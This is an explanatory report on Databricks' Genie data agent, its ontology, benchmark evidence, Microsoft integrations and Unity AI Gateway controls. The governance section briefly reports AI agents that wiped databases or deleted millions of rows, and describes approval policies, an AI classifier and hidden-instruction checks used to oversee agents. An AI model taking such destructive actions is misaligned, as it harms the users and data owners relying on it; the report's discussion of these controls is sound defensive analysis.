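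Genie can't extract knowledge that exists only in someone's memory. For example, an engineer may remember that the app failed to record workouts for a week in August, which makes the quarter's figure too low. The engineer has to write this down before Genie can use it. To make this easier, Databricks lets any user draft a Page or suggest a change to one, and Genie Code can turn a batch of existing documents into draft Pages. Genie One can also suggest saving a fact that comes up in conversation, but it saves the fact to that user's private memory, so colleagues don't benefit.

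### A question the data cannot answer

If the director asks how many active users were over 60 and the company has never recorded ages, the right response is that the data does not contain the answer, however "active" is defined. Databricks' research team lists such questions as a difficulty for AI systems that work with data. A programmer can test whether code works, but a question about a business usually has no known answer to check against.

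Genie can ask a follow-up question when it cannot produce an answer. It can also try several lines of analysis and combine the results, which the research team calls parallel thinking. This reduces errors in the analysis, but several attempts can still use the same unsuitable substitute, such as an account's age instead of its owner's. The team reported better overall accuracy but gave no separate figure for how often Genie detects that it cannot answer a question.

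Faulty records cause a related problem. If Ana had two unlinked accounts, one on her phone and one on the web, the query would count her as two people. Alase and Tomlinson warn that good descriptions and definitions cannot make up for this, and tell companies to match duplicate records before they work on context. They leave each company to write its own test questions and expected answers for Genie One. Those tests should include a few questions for which the expected answer is that the data is insufficient.

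## Whether business context makes AI answers more accurate

Business context makes AI answers about company data more accurate, mainly when it includes rules that the AI couldn't find in the data itself. In experiments published in 2026, such rules raised the accuracy of AI systems by 17 to 51 percentage points. Descriptions of what the data contains helped much less, and on average they didn't help the strongest models at all. Databricks' own tests compare Genie with competing products, so they don't show how much of its advantage comes from Genie Ontology.

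### The companies' argument

When Databricks launched Genie Ontology, Sundell and colleagues blamed poor AI answers on context that is scattered across dashboards, documents and chats. An AI system that doesn't find this context fills the gaps with guesses, they wrote, or searches for it step by step, which is slow and expensive. The July partnership announcement relied on the same reasoning, which has three premises:

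1. AI gets questions about company data wrong mainly because it lacks business context.
2. A context layer such as Genie Ontology can supply that context.
3. With the context, answers become more accurate and cost less.

A company might agree that its AI lacks definitions but doubt that software can extract the right ones from old dashboards. Correct definitions might also improve the answers while making each question more expensive.

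### Why AI gets company questions wrong

Pinal Dave, a database consultant, has watched three companies give their business staff text-to-SQL, software that turns ordinary questions into SQL queries. All three stopped using it within a few months. In *Text to SQL*, Dave (2026) says the software writes SQL well enough, but the hard part is determining which table to trust and which meaning of a word the user intended. His account fits Microsoft and Databricks' argument, but it is based on one consultant's experience with three clients.

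In *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?*, Patel, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as an AI agent on two sets of data questions and sorted its failures by cause. More than 60% came from misreading the question, choosing the wrong table or metric, or mixing up identifiers. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol itself to sort the failures. Two of the paper's authors, Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, co-founded Databricks.

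One of those two sets is the Data Agent Benchmark, created by Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026). In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, they found that the best agent got 57% right on the first attempt. They traced 90% of failures to a wrong plan or a faulty implementation, not to the choice of data. The two findings sound different but may partly describe the same mistakes. If an agent counts everyone who opened a fitness app when the company counts only people who finished a workout, one researcher could call that a misread question and another a wrong plan.

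The cause of failure also varies with the model. *CODA-BENCH* (2026) sorted 200 failures by hand. Faulty analysis code caused 44% of GPT-5.5's failures, and trouble finding the right data caused 33%. For Kimi-K2.6, a weaker model, trouble finding the right data caused 41% and faulty code caused 35%.

Missing context is therefore a major cause of wrong answers, but these studies don't show that it is the main one. They also count errors on test questions, whereas a company may abandon an AI project because of cost, security risks or a lack of interest among staff.

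### What current benchmark scores measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. On the best-known ones for text-to-SQL, AI has improved quickly:

- **BIRD** asks questions about realistic databases. The top score on its leaderboard rose from just below 70% in 2024 to 82% in August 2026, according to Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*. They put the strongest general models in the mid-80s and people at about 93%, and trained a specialised model that beat the human score.
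- **Spider 2.0** uses company databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. On the version that runs on Snowflake's platform, XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* leaderboard showed a top score of 90.3% in May 2026. An early agent that used OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 23.6%.
- **BEAVER** takes its questions from real companies' data warehouses. In 2024 GPT-4o got almost none of them right, but that model is far behind today's.

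BIRD and Spider 2.0 both supply business context, so high scores on them show that AI can write SQL once someone has explained the data, not that it can manage without that explanation. BIRD normally gives a hint with each question, such as what a code means or how to calculate a figure. When BIRD's creators removed the hints in 2023, GPT-4's score fell from 55% to 35% and human experts' scores fell from 93% to 72%. Spider 2.0's Snowflake version includes prepared documentation.

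Small differences near the top of the leaderboards also mean little, because the answer keys contain many mistakes. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found error rates of 52.8% in BIRD and 62.8% in Spider 2.0's Snowflake version. Correcting the BIRD answers moved some systems by as many as nine places.

### Databricks' June 2026 test

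In June 2026 Databricks gave 28 data-analysis questions to Genie and to several coding agents, which are AI agents that write and run software. Sundell and colleagues reported that Genie answered 84.5% correctly on the first attempt, while the best coding agent scored 52.4% and the weakest 25%. Databricks chose the questions and did not name the coding agents.

Databricks probably asked each of the 28 questions three times, although it did not describe the procedure. A single answer to each question could not produce a score of 84.5%, because 23 correct answers would give 82.1% and 24 would give 85.7%. All three percentages are possible with 84 answers.

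| Agent | Correct answers out of 84 (inferred) | Share | Rough 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | 71 | 84.5% | ±13 points |
| Best coding agent | 44 | 52.4% | ±18 points |
| Weakest coding agent | 21 | 25.0% | ±16 points |

The margins indicate how much the scores could change by chance with a different 28 questions of the same kind. For Genie the calculation is:

1.96 × √(0.845 × 0.155 ÷ 28) ≈ 0.13

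The sample size is 28, not 84, because repeating a question shows how consistent an agent is but not how it would handle other questions. The 32-point gap between Genie and the best coding agent has a margin of error of about 23 points, so the real gap could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 55 points. Genie's lead is unlikely to be luck, but its size is very uncertain. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many questions.

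Even a precise gap would not measure the effect of the ontology, because Genie also has its own search system, instructions and combination of models. The published figures are consistent with Genie scoring 75% without the ontology, which would then account for less than a third of the lead, or 55%, in which case the ontology would account for nearly all of it.

Databricks' announcement compares different products, but some readers have taken the result as a before-and-after comparison. A blog post by the software company Atlan quotes a report by the news site ITdaily that accuracy rose from 50% to 84.5% "once context was applied". Mailendiran asked in *Genie Ontology Benchmark*, a post on Databricks' community forum, whether anyone had tested Genie with and without the ontology, and had received no replies by September 2026.

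### Databricks' other comparisons

Databricks has published three other comparisons with coding agents. In March, Databricks (2026) reported that Genie Code succeeded on 77.1% of data science tasks, compared with 32.1% for a leading coding agent. The announcement did not give the number of tasks.

In May, a month before the launch of Genie Ontology, Databricks reported that Genie scored over 90% on an internal benchmark on which a leading coding agent scored 32%. It credited three techniques:

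- **Knowledge search.** Genie builds search indexes from the company's tables, dashboards and documents, and uses several at once. This improved its results by up to 40% in separate tests of finding the right table.
- **Parallel attempts.** Working through a question in several ways raised accuracy with both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it took more time and computing.
- **Several models.** Databricks found that different models have complementary strengths, and that combining them with further tuning also cut costs and delays.

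Only the knowledge search supplies business context. A coding agent could also make parallel attempts or use several models, so part of the improvement doesn't come from context. The 40% figure measures how well Genie finds tables, which is one step towards a correct answer.

Databricks published the largest comparison, *Why A Frontier Data Agent Outperforms General Coding Agents*, on 23 July, the day of the partnership announcement, according to its website. The company says it gave Genie Code and three competing coding agents 401 tasks from its own staff's work. Each agent had 20 minutes per task. The competitors could reach Databricks through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data.

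| Agent | Accuracy | Average cost per task | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie Code | 76.6% | $0.55 | $0.72 |
| Coding agent 1 | 72.1% | $1.09 | $1.51 |
| Coding agent 2 | 55.9% | $0.91 | $1.63 |
| Coding agent 3 | 56.1% | $1.16 | $2.07 |

The last column divides the cost per task by the accuracy. Genie Code was 4.5 points more accurate than its closest competitor, but the margin of error is roughly 6 points, so the two may be equally accurate. Its cost advantage is much clearer, although the dollar figures are Databricks' estimates of what a customer would pay. The two weaker agents lost many points because they ran out of time on very large tables.

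Databricks switched Genie Ontology off for this test because not all customers had it yet. The lower cost therefore came from Genie Code's other features, such as its search and its memory of which tables people use. Databricks expects the ontology to widen the lead, but the larger gap in June does not confirm this because that test used a different product and different questions.

All four comparisons also predate the second generation of Genie, which Databricks (2026) launched in November.

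### The same questions with and without definitions

In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) isolated the effect of context by giving each model the same 100 questions about a retail database, with and without a document of definitions. The document was about four kilobytes, or roughly two pages, and contained formulas, naming conventions and rules for ambiguous words. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored between 45.5% and 50.5% without it and between 67.7% and 68.7% with it.

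Both researchers work for Cube, which sells a semantic layer. Their test also gave each model only one attempt and no access to the data, whereas an agent such as Genie can run a query, detect an odd result and try again. Even with the document, the models got almost a third of the questions wrong.

In a more detailed experiment, *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, Ye (2026) gave agents tools to explore the data and asked them questions about a payments company's fees. The company's manual explains that an empty field in a fee rule means the rule applies to every value, which nobody could guess from the tables. Suppose one rule charges 10 cents for cards of brand A, and another charges 5 cents and leaves the brand empty. Both rules apply to a payment with a brand A card, so the fee is 15 cents. An AI model that reads the empty field as "unknown" would apply only the first rule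 and answer 10 cents.

Ye tested four models under four conditions. In one, the agent had tools for looking up definitions. In another, it had the same tools, but Ye had emptied the definitions, so lookups returned nothing. The table shows the share of hard questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Table structure only | Lookup tools, no definitions | Whole manual in the prompt | Lookup tools with definitions |
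|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.9% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.6% | 22.6% | 42.9% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.9% | 38.0% | 23.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0% | 51.2% | 50.3% | 77.4% |

Adding the definitions to the same tools raised accuracy by 26 to 36 points, while the tools alone added 0 to 15. When GPT-5.6 Sol could look up the definitions one rule at a time, it included every fee condition that a question needed in 98% of its queries, compared with only 4% when the whole manual was in its prompt. This result supports the design of products such as Genie, which search for the relevant piece of context instead of giving the model everything.

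The definitions improved answers about fees, the subject they covered, which accounted for 294 of the 332 hard questions. On the other 38, they gave no detectable advantage over the manual. Defining a company's sales figures would therefore probably not improve answers about its staffing.

Syren, a consultancy, worked with a Databricks employee on a smaller test of this kind, using an older version of Genie. Dasgupta describes the method in *How to Build High-Accuracy AI/BI Genie Spaces with Metadata Engineering and Benchmarking*. According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev, Genie scored 53% on 15 supply-chain questions at the start, 80% with better descriptions of the data and 100% with full metric definitions and example queries. These scores correspond to 8, 12 and 15 correct answers. The team used the test results to decide what to improve next, so the perfect score does not show how Genie would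 do on new questions.

Correct definitions also don't prevent every error. In *GROUND* (2026), agents with approved definitions in their prompts calculated every metric as defined, but on 35–47% of questions they broke the rules about which rows a user may see. A company has to enforce such rules outside the model.

### Where useful context comes from

Genie Ontology extracts much of its context automatically, so its value depends on whether software can find the rules that matter. Agrawal, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Living Context Graphs*, tested this on three BIRD databases. They work for Genloop, a company that builds such software. They set aside 146 questions that depended on business rules missing from the table structure, and gave the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, different kinds of context:

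| Context | Correct answers out of 146 |
|---|---|
| Table structure only | 19 |
| Descriptions that software wrote from the data | 20 |
| Table structure and five similar past questions with their correct SQL | 35 |
| Rules learned from past questions, after a check | 53 |
| Rules learned from past questions, without a check | 29 |

Automatically generated descriptions of the tables barely improved accuracy, because the tables didn't contain the missing rules. Rules learned from past questions helped a lot, but nearly three-quarters of that gain disappeared when the system accepted every rule it proposed. The learning also relied on past questions with known correct answers, and most companies have few of these.

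Genie Ontology also learns from past work, but it ranks its findings partly by how widely people use them, a weaker check than comparing them with known correct answers.

Past queries seem to be a very good source of business context. *Analytics Agent Bench* (Sikaria, 2026) describes more than 150 runs of an agent on 107 real business questions. With only the table definitions, the agent answered 32% of the questions correctly, and in one case its estimate of how much of the sales pipeline a conference had influenced was 4.4 times too high. It answered 83% correctly with metric definitions extracted from analysts' past queries and checked against the data. Written documentation, hand-built semantic views and an ontology never raised its accuracy above 44%, although people spent about 160 hours on the hand-built setups.

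The agent also scored higher with metrics written as SQL (84%) than with the same logic in English (75%). The whole difference came from questions that required combining tables. This is a reason for Databricks customers to put a complicated calculation in a metric view instead of describing it on a Page.

These results favour the general idea behind Genie Ontology over hand-written documentation alone, but they don't show that Databricks' version extracts the right rules. Writing for Databricks, Alase and Tomlinson say that the ontology works from the first day, but that the highest accuracy depends on how well the customer has prepared its data.

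### Whether context lowers the cost

An agent needs fewer steps when the context shows it where to look, but it also has to read that context, and customers pay for the text that a model reads. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on 1,514 tasks with seven models. A semantic layer cut the number of calls to the model by 22–30% but raised the cost per task by 14–86%, depending on the type of model. Most of the researchers work for Oracle, which sells databases.

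In Ye's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $21.32 with the lookup tools and definitions and $14.52 with only the table structure. But it answered many more questions correctly with the tools and definitions, so the cost per correct answer fell from about 8 cents to 7. On the two cheapest models, the definitions also lowered the total cost.

Agrawal and colleagues found that each query cost 2.3 to 3.3 times as much when they removed the index that picks out the relevant rules, while accuracy hardly changed. Cost savings therefore depend on how the product organises the context, and Databricks has published no cost figures for Genie with and without the ontology.

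### Whether stronger models need less context

Better models need less help finding data and writing queries. Patel and colleagues found that with o3, a model from early 2025, a specialised data agent beat a general coding agent on one of their two benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the general agent won on both. The specialised agents were research systems and did not include Genie. Still, the finding suggests that a product whose main advantage is a better procedure could lose that advantage as models improve.

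A description of the data does not always help the strongest models. Sourati and colleagues tested a semantic layer that an AI model had written from the data, without any answers. It raised accuracy by 4.6 points for two weaker models that tended to quit early. For Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 points, which is practically no change.

These three models normally inspect the data before they answer, but with the layer they sometimes skipped this step. In those runs, their accuracy fell from 68% to 31%. The layer was rarely wrong. In the researchers' example, it correctly describes a sales table as listing a price for each product. An agent that relies on this description may use the price column and never notice a second one with discounted prices.

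This result may differ from Ye's because the two experiments supplied different information. Sourati and colleagues' layer described data that a capable agent could inspect for itself. Ye's definitions contained rules from a manual, which an agent could not learn by searching the tables. A small test by Melwani, a working student at the software company dltHub, fits this explanation. On public data about drug side effects, a model answered all 10 questions correctly with or without an ontology. On a company's private data, an ontology raised its score from 3 to 10 out of 10.

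The benefit may be shrinking as models improve, even for unwritten rules. In Ye's experiment, the definitions added 36 points for the weakest model and 26 for the strongest. Stronger models also depended less on ready-made formulas. On 176 questions that a stored formula could have answered perfectly, GLM-5.3-Flash got 61% right with the definitions alone and GPT-5.6 Sol got 95%. On questions that needed reasoning beyond the definitions and stored formulas, such as what would happen if a fee changed, GPT-5.6 Sol got only 56%.

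GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, so the benefit could be smaller today, but it is unlikely to disappear for rules that no model can look up. Patel and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol gained 19 points from notes it had written after working through 12 sample questions. The notes took less than three minutes and about $1 to produce. A much longer set of notes on the databases' structure cost nearly $10 and slightly lowered accuracy.

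If models can write such notes cheaply, companies may have less need to buy a context layer from a supplier. According to Kerner (2026), in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*, the agent OpenAI launched in September 2026 instead gathers context from a company's messages, files and dashboards when someone asks a question, without building a permanent store. OpenAI has published no accuracy figure for the agent, so customers cannot yet compare this approach with Genie's.

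## How Genie reaches company data from Microsoft's products

Staff can ask Genie questions from Teams, Copilot and Excel without opening Databricks. The Microsoft product sends the question to Databricks, where Genie works out the answer, and then displays the result. The July 2026 announcement described eleven Microsoft products and services as "deeply integrated" with Databricks, but several of the connections were still in beta or preview.

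### Four degrees of integration

"Integration" can mean anything from a hyperlink to one AI system handing work to another:

| Degree | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Link | One product opens the other | The "Explore in Databricks" link in a Genie answer |
| Copying connector | Software copies data from one product into the other | The SharePoint connector, which loads office files into Databricks tables |
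| Query in place | One product reads data that stays in the other | Microsoft Fabric reading a Databricks table |
| Tool call | An assistant in one product gives a task to an assistant in the other | Copilot Cowork asking Genie for a figure |

A higher degree isn't always better. A month-end copy of the accounts is useful because it doesn't change, and a tool call has more steps that can go wrong.

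A Power BI report can import a copy of a Databricks table and refresh it on a schedule, or it can query the table each time someone opens the report. Neither method needs Genie, because whoever built the report has already chosen the data and the calculation.

The Genie app in Teams is simpler than a tool call because it passes the user's question to Genie without a second assistant in between.

### A question from a Teams thread

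Suppose the fitness company's director types `@Databricks Genie` in a Teams channel, followed by "How many active users did we have last quarter?" A Microsoft 365 administrator has already installed the app and approved its permissions, which include reading messages in the channels where it is installed. Databricks describes what happens next:

1. **Sign-in.** On first use, the app asks for the address of the company's Databricks workspace, the area where its staff use Databricks. The director then logs in, and Entra, Microsoft's identity service, confirms who the director is.
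2. **Routing.** Teams sends the question to a central Databricks service, which forwards it to the workspace.
3. **Interpretation.** Genie looks up what "active users" means and writes a SQL query.
4. **Query.** Databricks chooses a SQL warehouse, a group of machines for running queries, that the director is allowed to use. The query runs with the director's own permissions.
5. **Reply.** The answer, 2, returns through the central service and appears in the thread with its sources. If Genie has drawn a chart, it appears as an image.

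By default everyone in the channel sees the reply, including people who could not have run the query themselves.

The first step can fail even for staff who have access to Databricks. Some companies don't let employees approve new applications in Entra, so they can't log in until an administrator approves Databricks for the whole company.

The central service is in Azure's East US 2 region, wherever the customer is. Databricks needs this service because Teams can only send requests to a fixed address. A German company can keep its data and its AI processing in Europe, but questions and answers still pass through the United States. Databricks says the service doesn't store or log them and keeps only a record of which Teams customer belongs to which workspace. That may not satisfy a company whose rules forbid data from leaving Europe.

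Microsoft Teams cannot reach Databricks over a private network link. If a company has closed its workspace to the public internet, an administrator has to add a rule that admits the app and keeps other public traffic out.

A channel's owner can also pin a Genie Agent, so that every new question there goes to the same specialised assistant. The fitness company could pin one that uses the product department's definition of an active user, which would make the channel less likely to get answers of 2 one day and 4 the next. Microsoft says the feedback buttons are in Databricks, not Teams, so users have to follow an answer's source link to report that it looks wrong.

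### The same question from Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is Microsoft's assistant for multi-step office tasks. Suppose the director asks it to draft a one-page note for the board about last quarter's active users. Cowork can write the note, but it has to get the number of active users from Genie, which it does through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

MCP gives the two systems separate roles. The server, here Genie, offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The client, here Cowork, gives this list to its AI model, which decides when to use a tool. Databricks' *Genie One MCP server* lists five tools, of which two are enough for the director's note:

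1. Cowork calls `genie_ask` with the question as text.
2. Genie starts work and immediately returns a conversation number, a response number and the status "in progress".
3. Cowork calls `genie_poll_response` until the status changes to "completed".
4. It receives the answer with a link to the full conversation in Databricks, and puts the figure in the note.

Cowork can then ask, "Break that down by platform," with the same conversation number, and Genie will know what "that" refers to.

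This route has two weaknesses that the Teams app avoids or reduces. Cowork's model writes the question that Genie receives, and if it leaves out a detail such as "last quarter", Genie may give a correct answer to a question the user didn't ask. Genie also shortens long tables so that they don't fill the client's working memory. An assistant that adds up a shortened table will get the wrong total, so it needs to fetch the complete result first with another tool, `genie_get_query_result`.

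A common standard reduces the number of connections developers need. Linking four assistants to five company systems one pair at a time would require 4 × 5 = 20 connections. With MCP, each assistant needs one client and each system needs one server, for a total of nine pieces of software.

Databricks also offers plugins that connect ChatGPT, Claude and Cursor to the same Genie server, so Microsoft's assistants don't have exclusive access. These plugins may be easier to set up than the one for Microsoft Copilot Cowork. For ChatGPT, an administrator finds the plugin, enters the workspace's address and publishes the plugin. The July instructions in Databricks' *Genie plugin for Microsoft Copilot Cowork* required administrators to create a login connection in Databricks, register it with Microsoft, edit a configuration file and install the package with a command-line program.

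People who followed the July instructions may have had to change their settings since. The instructions specify a type of permission used by the beta version of Genie's server, which Databricks planned to switch off on 30 November 2026. The finished version uses a different type of permission.

Companies can also add Genie to agents they build themselves. According to Microsoft, developers using Microsoft Foundry can choose Genie from a catalogue of tools and connect it to an agent. Microsoft's *Describe the Copilot Studio agent as an integration path for Genie* describes how Genie connects to agents in Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents with little programming. An agent built there can combine Genie's answer with information from other sources and reply in Teams.

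The connection also works in the other direction, with Genie as the client that reaches emails and files in Microsoft 365 through the tools. Databricks reports that Genie One has been able to search Microsoft 365 and act in it as a finished feature since 10 September. Databricks' *Notes de version AI/BI et Genie One 2026* (2026) adds that MCP tools became generally available in Genie Agents on 20 November.

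### One copy of the data in OneLake

In zero-copy sharing, a second platform receives only a table's metadata, such as its name, columns and location, and reads the original files. Databricks and Fabric can share data through OneLake in three ways:

| Arrangement | Where the files are | What the other platform has |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks reads Fabric's data | OneLake | An entry in Unity Catalog that points to the files |
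| Fabric reads Databricks' data | Azure Data Lake Storage, Azure's general store for large amounts of data | An entry in Fabric that points to the files |
| Databricks stores its own tables in OneLake | OneLake | An entry in Fabric, once someone publishes the tables there |

In the first arrangement, an administrator connects Unity Catalog to OneLake, and Databricks keeps its list of Fabric's tables up to date. Microsoft says queries run on Databricks' machines while the data stays in OneLake. Microsoft calls the second arrangement "mirroring", which is misleading because Fabric mirrors only the catalogue and leaves the data where it is.

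Copying data adds storage and operating costs. Suppose a company has 50 terabytes in Databricks and copies all of it to OneLake each night. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, the second copy adds $1,000 a month. The company also pays for the machines that make the copy and for staff to repair the process when it fails. Conway and Ulag (2025), an executive from each partner company, say in *Microsoft and Databricks* that a single copy eliminates "costly duplication", but they give no figures.

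Copies also go out of date. In the small shop's `sales` table, paid orders in the North came to $65. If a customer returns the $25 lamp at 9 a.m., the correct total falls to $40. A Fabric report that reads the original files shows $40 the next time it runs its query, but a report based on last night's copy shows $65 until the next copy is ready.

Some changes take time to appear, even though the data isn't copied. According to *Extending interoperability*, a post by preshah on Microsoft's Fabric community site, changes in one environment show up in the other immediately, but this applies to rows. Fabric checks Unity Catalog at intervals for new tables, deleted tables and changed columns, according to the same post, although users can force an update. Fabric can only read the published tables, so any correction has to be made in Databricks.

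With zero-copy sharing, customers still pay for the machines that run each query, although Databricks has said that data in Unity Catalog becomes available in OneLake without "additional costs". To store Databricks tables in OneLake, customers also need a Fabric workspace with active capacity, which is the computing power that Microsoft sells for Fabric. A company that uses only Databricks would therefore have to add Fabric to store its tables this way.

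Storing tables in OneLake also weakened access control, at least in the beta. Microsoft warns that anyone with more than a viewer's role in the Fabric workspace can read, change and delete the stored data, even if Unity Catalog gives them no access. It advises companies to keep these tables in a separate Fabric workspace and give as few people as possible access to it.

### The Excel add-in and writing back

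The Excel add-in opens a Databricks panel beside the spreadsheet, from which users can import data without writing SQL. *Unifying Data and Governance in the Agentic Era* (Gritz, Webb and colleagues, 2026) notes that they can also import from metric views. An analyst who does this gets the company's agreed formula for counting active users instead of rebuilding it in a cell.

Since August, users have also been able to ask Genie One questions in the panel and import the tables it returns as ordinary rows and columns. Databricks' *Use Genie in Microsoft Excel* says that Genie answers from the data in Databricks and does not read the spreadsheet. If the shop's manager has typed sales targets into the sheet, Genie can supply the actual sales, but the manager has to compare the two with an Excel formula.

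Imported rows are a copy, so they can go out of date like the nightly copy in OneLake. Writing them back can also remove newer rows from the table. On 4 June Microsoft (2026) announced that the add-in could create a Databricks table from a spreadsheet or overwrite an existing one. Suppose an analyst at the shop imports the four orders in `sales` at 9 a.m. to correct a region. At 10 a.m. the shop records order 1005. If the analyst overwrites the table at 11 a.m. with the four corrected rows, order 1005 disappears from the current version.

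Delta Lake keeps replaced files for a while, so the data team can usually restore the order if someone notices in time. It would be safer for the analyst to write the correction to a new table and let the data team merge it. Overwriting suits tables that one person maintains, such as a list of sales targets.

### Release status in June 2026 and since

Software companies usually release features in stages. A beta is an early version that may change a lot. A public preview is open to all customers but still unfinished, and companies often exclude it from their service guarantees. A generally available feature is finished and fully supported.

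The table shows the main connections. "As of" gives the date of the status where no later change is known.

| Connection | June 2026 | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Power BI reads Databricks tables | Generally available | Generally available |
| Power Platform connector | Generally available | Generally available |
| Databricks reads OneLake | Generally available | Generally available |
| Fabric reads Databricks tables | Generally available | Generally available |
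| Databricks stores tables in OneLake | Beta | Beta, as of June |
| Genie in Teams | Beta | Public preview since July |
| Genie in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Beta | Beta, as of July |
| Genie in Copilot Cowork | Announced as available | Beta, as of July |
| Genie in Foundry and Copilot Studio | Public preview | Public preview since November 2025 |
| Excel add-in | Public preview | Public preview, as of August |
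| Genie in the Excel add-in | Not yet released | Public preview since August |
| SharePoint connector | Beta | Generally available since August |

Most of the finished connections move data or read it in place. The connections that bring Genie to office workers are newer, and most were unfinished when the companies called them deeply integrated.

The Teams app moved to public preview in July, and Genie's MCP server became generally available in September (Microsoft, 2026). By late November, Databricks' instructions for the Teams app no longer had a preview label, but Microsoft's notes up to September do not list a general release for the app.

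Databricks became able to read from OneLake roughly when the companies had forecast. Conway and Ulag expected a preview by the end of 2025. The February 2026 release notes list the beta (Microsoft, 2026), and the feature was generally available by June.

Microsoft's Ignite conference in November doesn't seem to have changed much about how Genie connects to Microsoft's products. InfoQ's highlights include Microsoft's plan to make Copilot the "operating system for work", but no new connection to Databricks. If the plan succeeds, more employees will start their work in Copilot, where Genie was last known to be in beta.

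## How permissions, agent actions and spending are controlled

On Databricks, Unity Catalog controls which data each person or agent can access, while Unity AI Gateway provides most of the controls on what agents can do and how much they can spend. Genie checks table permissions every time it runs a query, but those permissions don't always protect the answer once someone saves or shares it. The spending limits are approximate, and the rules for agents' actions were still in beta in November 2026.

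### What a person or agent may see

When someone asks Genie a question, the query runs under that person's identity, and no Genie setting can override the permissions in Unity Catalog, according to Microsoft's *Explain how Unity Catalog governs Genie answers across surfaces*. Sharing a Genie assistant with a colleague therefore doesn't give the colleague access to its tables.

Administrators can also restrict parts of a table. A row filter hides certain rows, and a column mask hides or replaces the values in a column. Suppose the small shop adds a filter to `sales` so that the manager of the North region sees only northern orders. If the manager asks Genie how much the shop sold, the answer is $65. The owner, who can see every order, gets $125. Each figure is correct for the rows that person may see, but the manager and the owner could easily mistake the difference for an error.

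An agent that works for a user can normally access everything that user can. Table permissions stop it from reading a colleague's salary, but not from deleting a file its user is allowed to delete.

### What an agent may do

In the Databricks blog post *Stop rogue AI*, Bilal cites agents that wiped databases or deleted millions of rows. Bilal writes that each agent stayed within the authority it had from its user. An MCP server makes the problem worse because, by default, it offers all its tools to any agent allowed to connect. An agent that needs to read a table may also get a tool that deletes tables.

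Administrators can remove a tool for everyone or write a service policy, a rule that the gateway applies to individual requests and responses. Databricks' *Service policies for AI securables* lists three possible results: allow, deny and ask for approval. In plain words, a policy for shared files might read:

- If the agent only wants to read a file, allow it.
- If it wants to change a file that belongs to the user it works for, allow it.
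- If it wants to change anyone else's file, ask for approval.

Nasi and Albano give similar examples in *What's new in Unity AI Gateway*. To apply this policy, the gateway has to know who owns the file. If the agent's request contains only a file number, the policy has to look up the owner, for example through a Python function that calls another service.

The agent's user, not the file's owner, approves the change. The policy therefore protects against an agent that acts without its user's knowledge, but not against a careless user. For one hour after an approval, identical requests go through without a new prompt, according to Databricks' *Create and attach a service policy*.

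Genie has its own approval prompts, which users can relax. In Teams, they can approve a tool once, for the whole chat or permanently. Since 24 September, Genie One has also been able to approve actions automatically for the rest of a chat. Databricks says an AI classifier compares each action with the user's request and blocks those that go beyond it. This saves time, but the classifier's check replaces the user's approval of each action.

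### One request through the gateway

Suppose an employee asks an agent to correct the price of a kettle in a shared price list that belongs to a colleague. The agent first calls an AI model to work out what to do and then calls a tool that edits files. Both calls pass through the gateway. Based on Databricks' *AI governance guide* and its documentation of policies and budgets, the process looks roughly like this:

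1. **Identity.** Databricks authenticates the request and identifies the employee behind it.
2. **Choice of model.** Unity Catalog checks that the employee may use the model the agent has requested. The company can also name a substitute in case that model fails.
3. **Content check.** Policies inspect the text before the model receives it. One built-in policy can find credit card numbers and mask them.
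4. **Tool call.** The model replies that the agent should edit the price list. The agent calls the file tool, and the policy above pauses the call until the employee approves it.
5. **Result check.** After the tool has run, policies can stop its output from reaching the agent. They cannot undo the edit.
6. **Log entry.** If an administrator has set up the log, the gateway records the request, the response and what each policy decided.
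7. **Budget.** The gateway adds the estimated cost of the model to the employee's total. If the total has reached a limit that blocks usage, it refuses further requests.

If a policy fails or takes too long, the gateway denies the request. This is the safer choice, but a faulty policy can stop everyone's work. Administrators can first run a policy in a mode that records its decisions without enforcing them.

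Most of the built-in content checks use a second AI model to assess text, and the result for the same text can vary. The check for card numbers and similar data uses fixed patterns, so it gives the same result every time. It adds less than 50 milliseconds, but it would not detect a confidential business plan.

Since 18 November, the gateway has by default checked a model's reply in pieces as the text appears, and it cannot recall text that the user has already seen. Companies can have it check the full reply first, but users then wait longer. Companies can also send text to an outside security firm for checking. If that check has the same priority as the company's own policy, the firm may receive the text even though the policy has already denied the request. Running the company's policy first avoids this.

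### Release status and the change of name

The July partnership announcement called the product Unity AI Gateway, which Databricks has since shortened to Unity Gateway. Ghodsi described the gateway as a way to control costs and access, but it did not become generally available until 4 August, 12 days after the announcement, under the shorter name.

| Function | Latest status |
|---|---|
| Permissions for models and tools in Unity Catalog | Generally available |
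| Gateway for model and tool calls | Generally available since 4 August |
| Service policies, including approval rules | Beta |
| Checks for hidden instructions in tool calls and results | Beta since 21 October |
| Single log of all gateway activity | Beta since 21 August |
| Budgets for models that Databricks hosts | No beta label; daily limits since 12 November |
| Budgets for models from other providers | Beta since 28 August |

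The dates come from Databricks' *Unity Gateway release notes* (2026) for Google Cloud, so they may differ on Azure. A company that doesn't allow beta software can use the permissions and the main budgets, but it can't yet use service policies to require approval before an agent edits a file.

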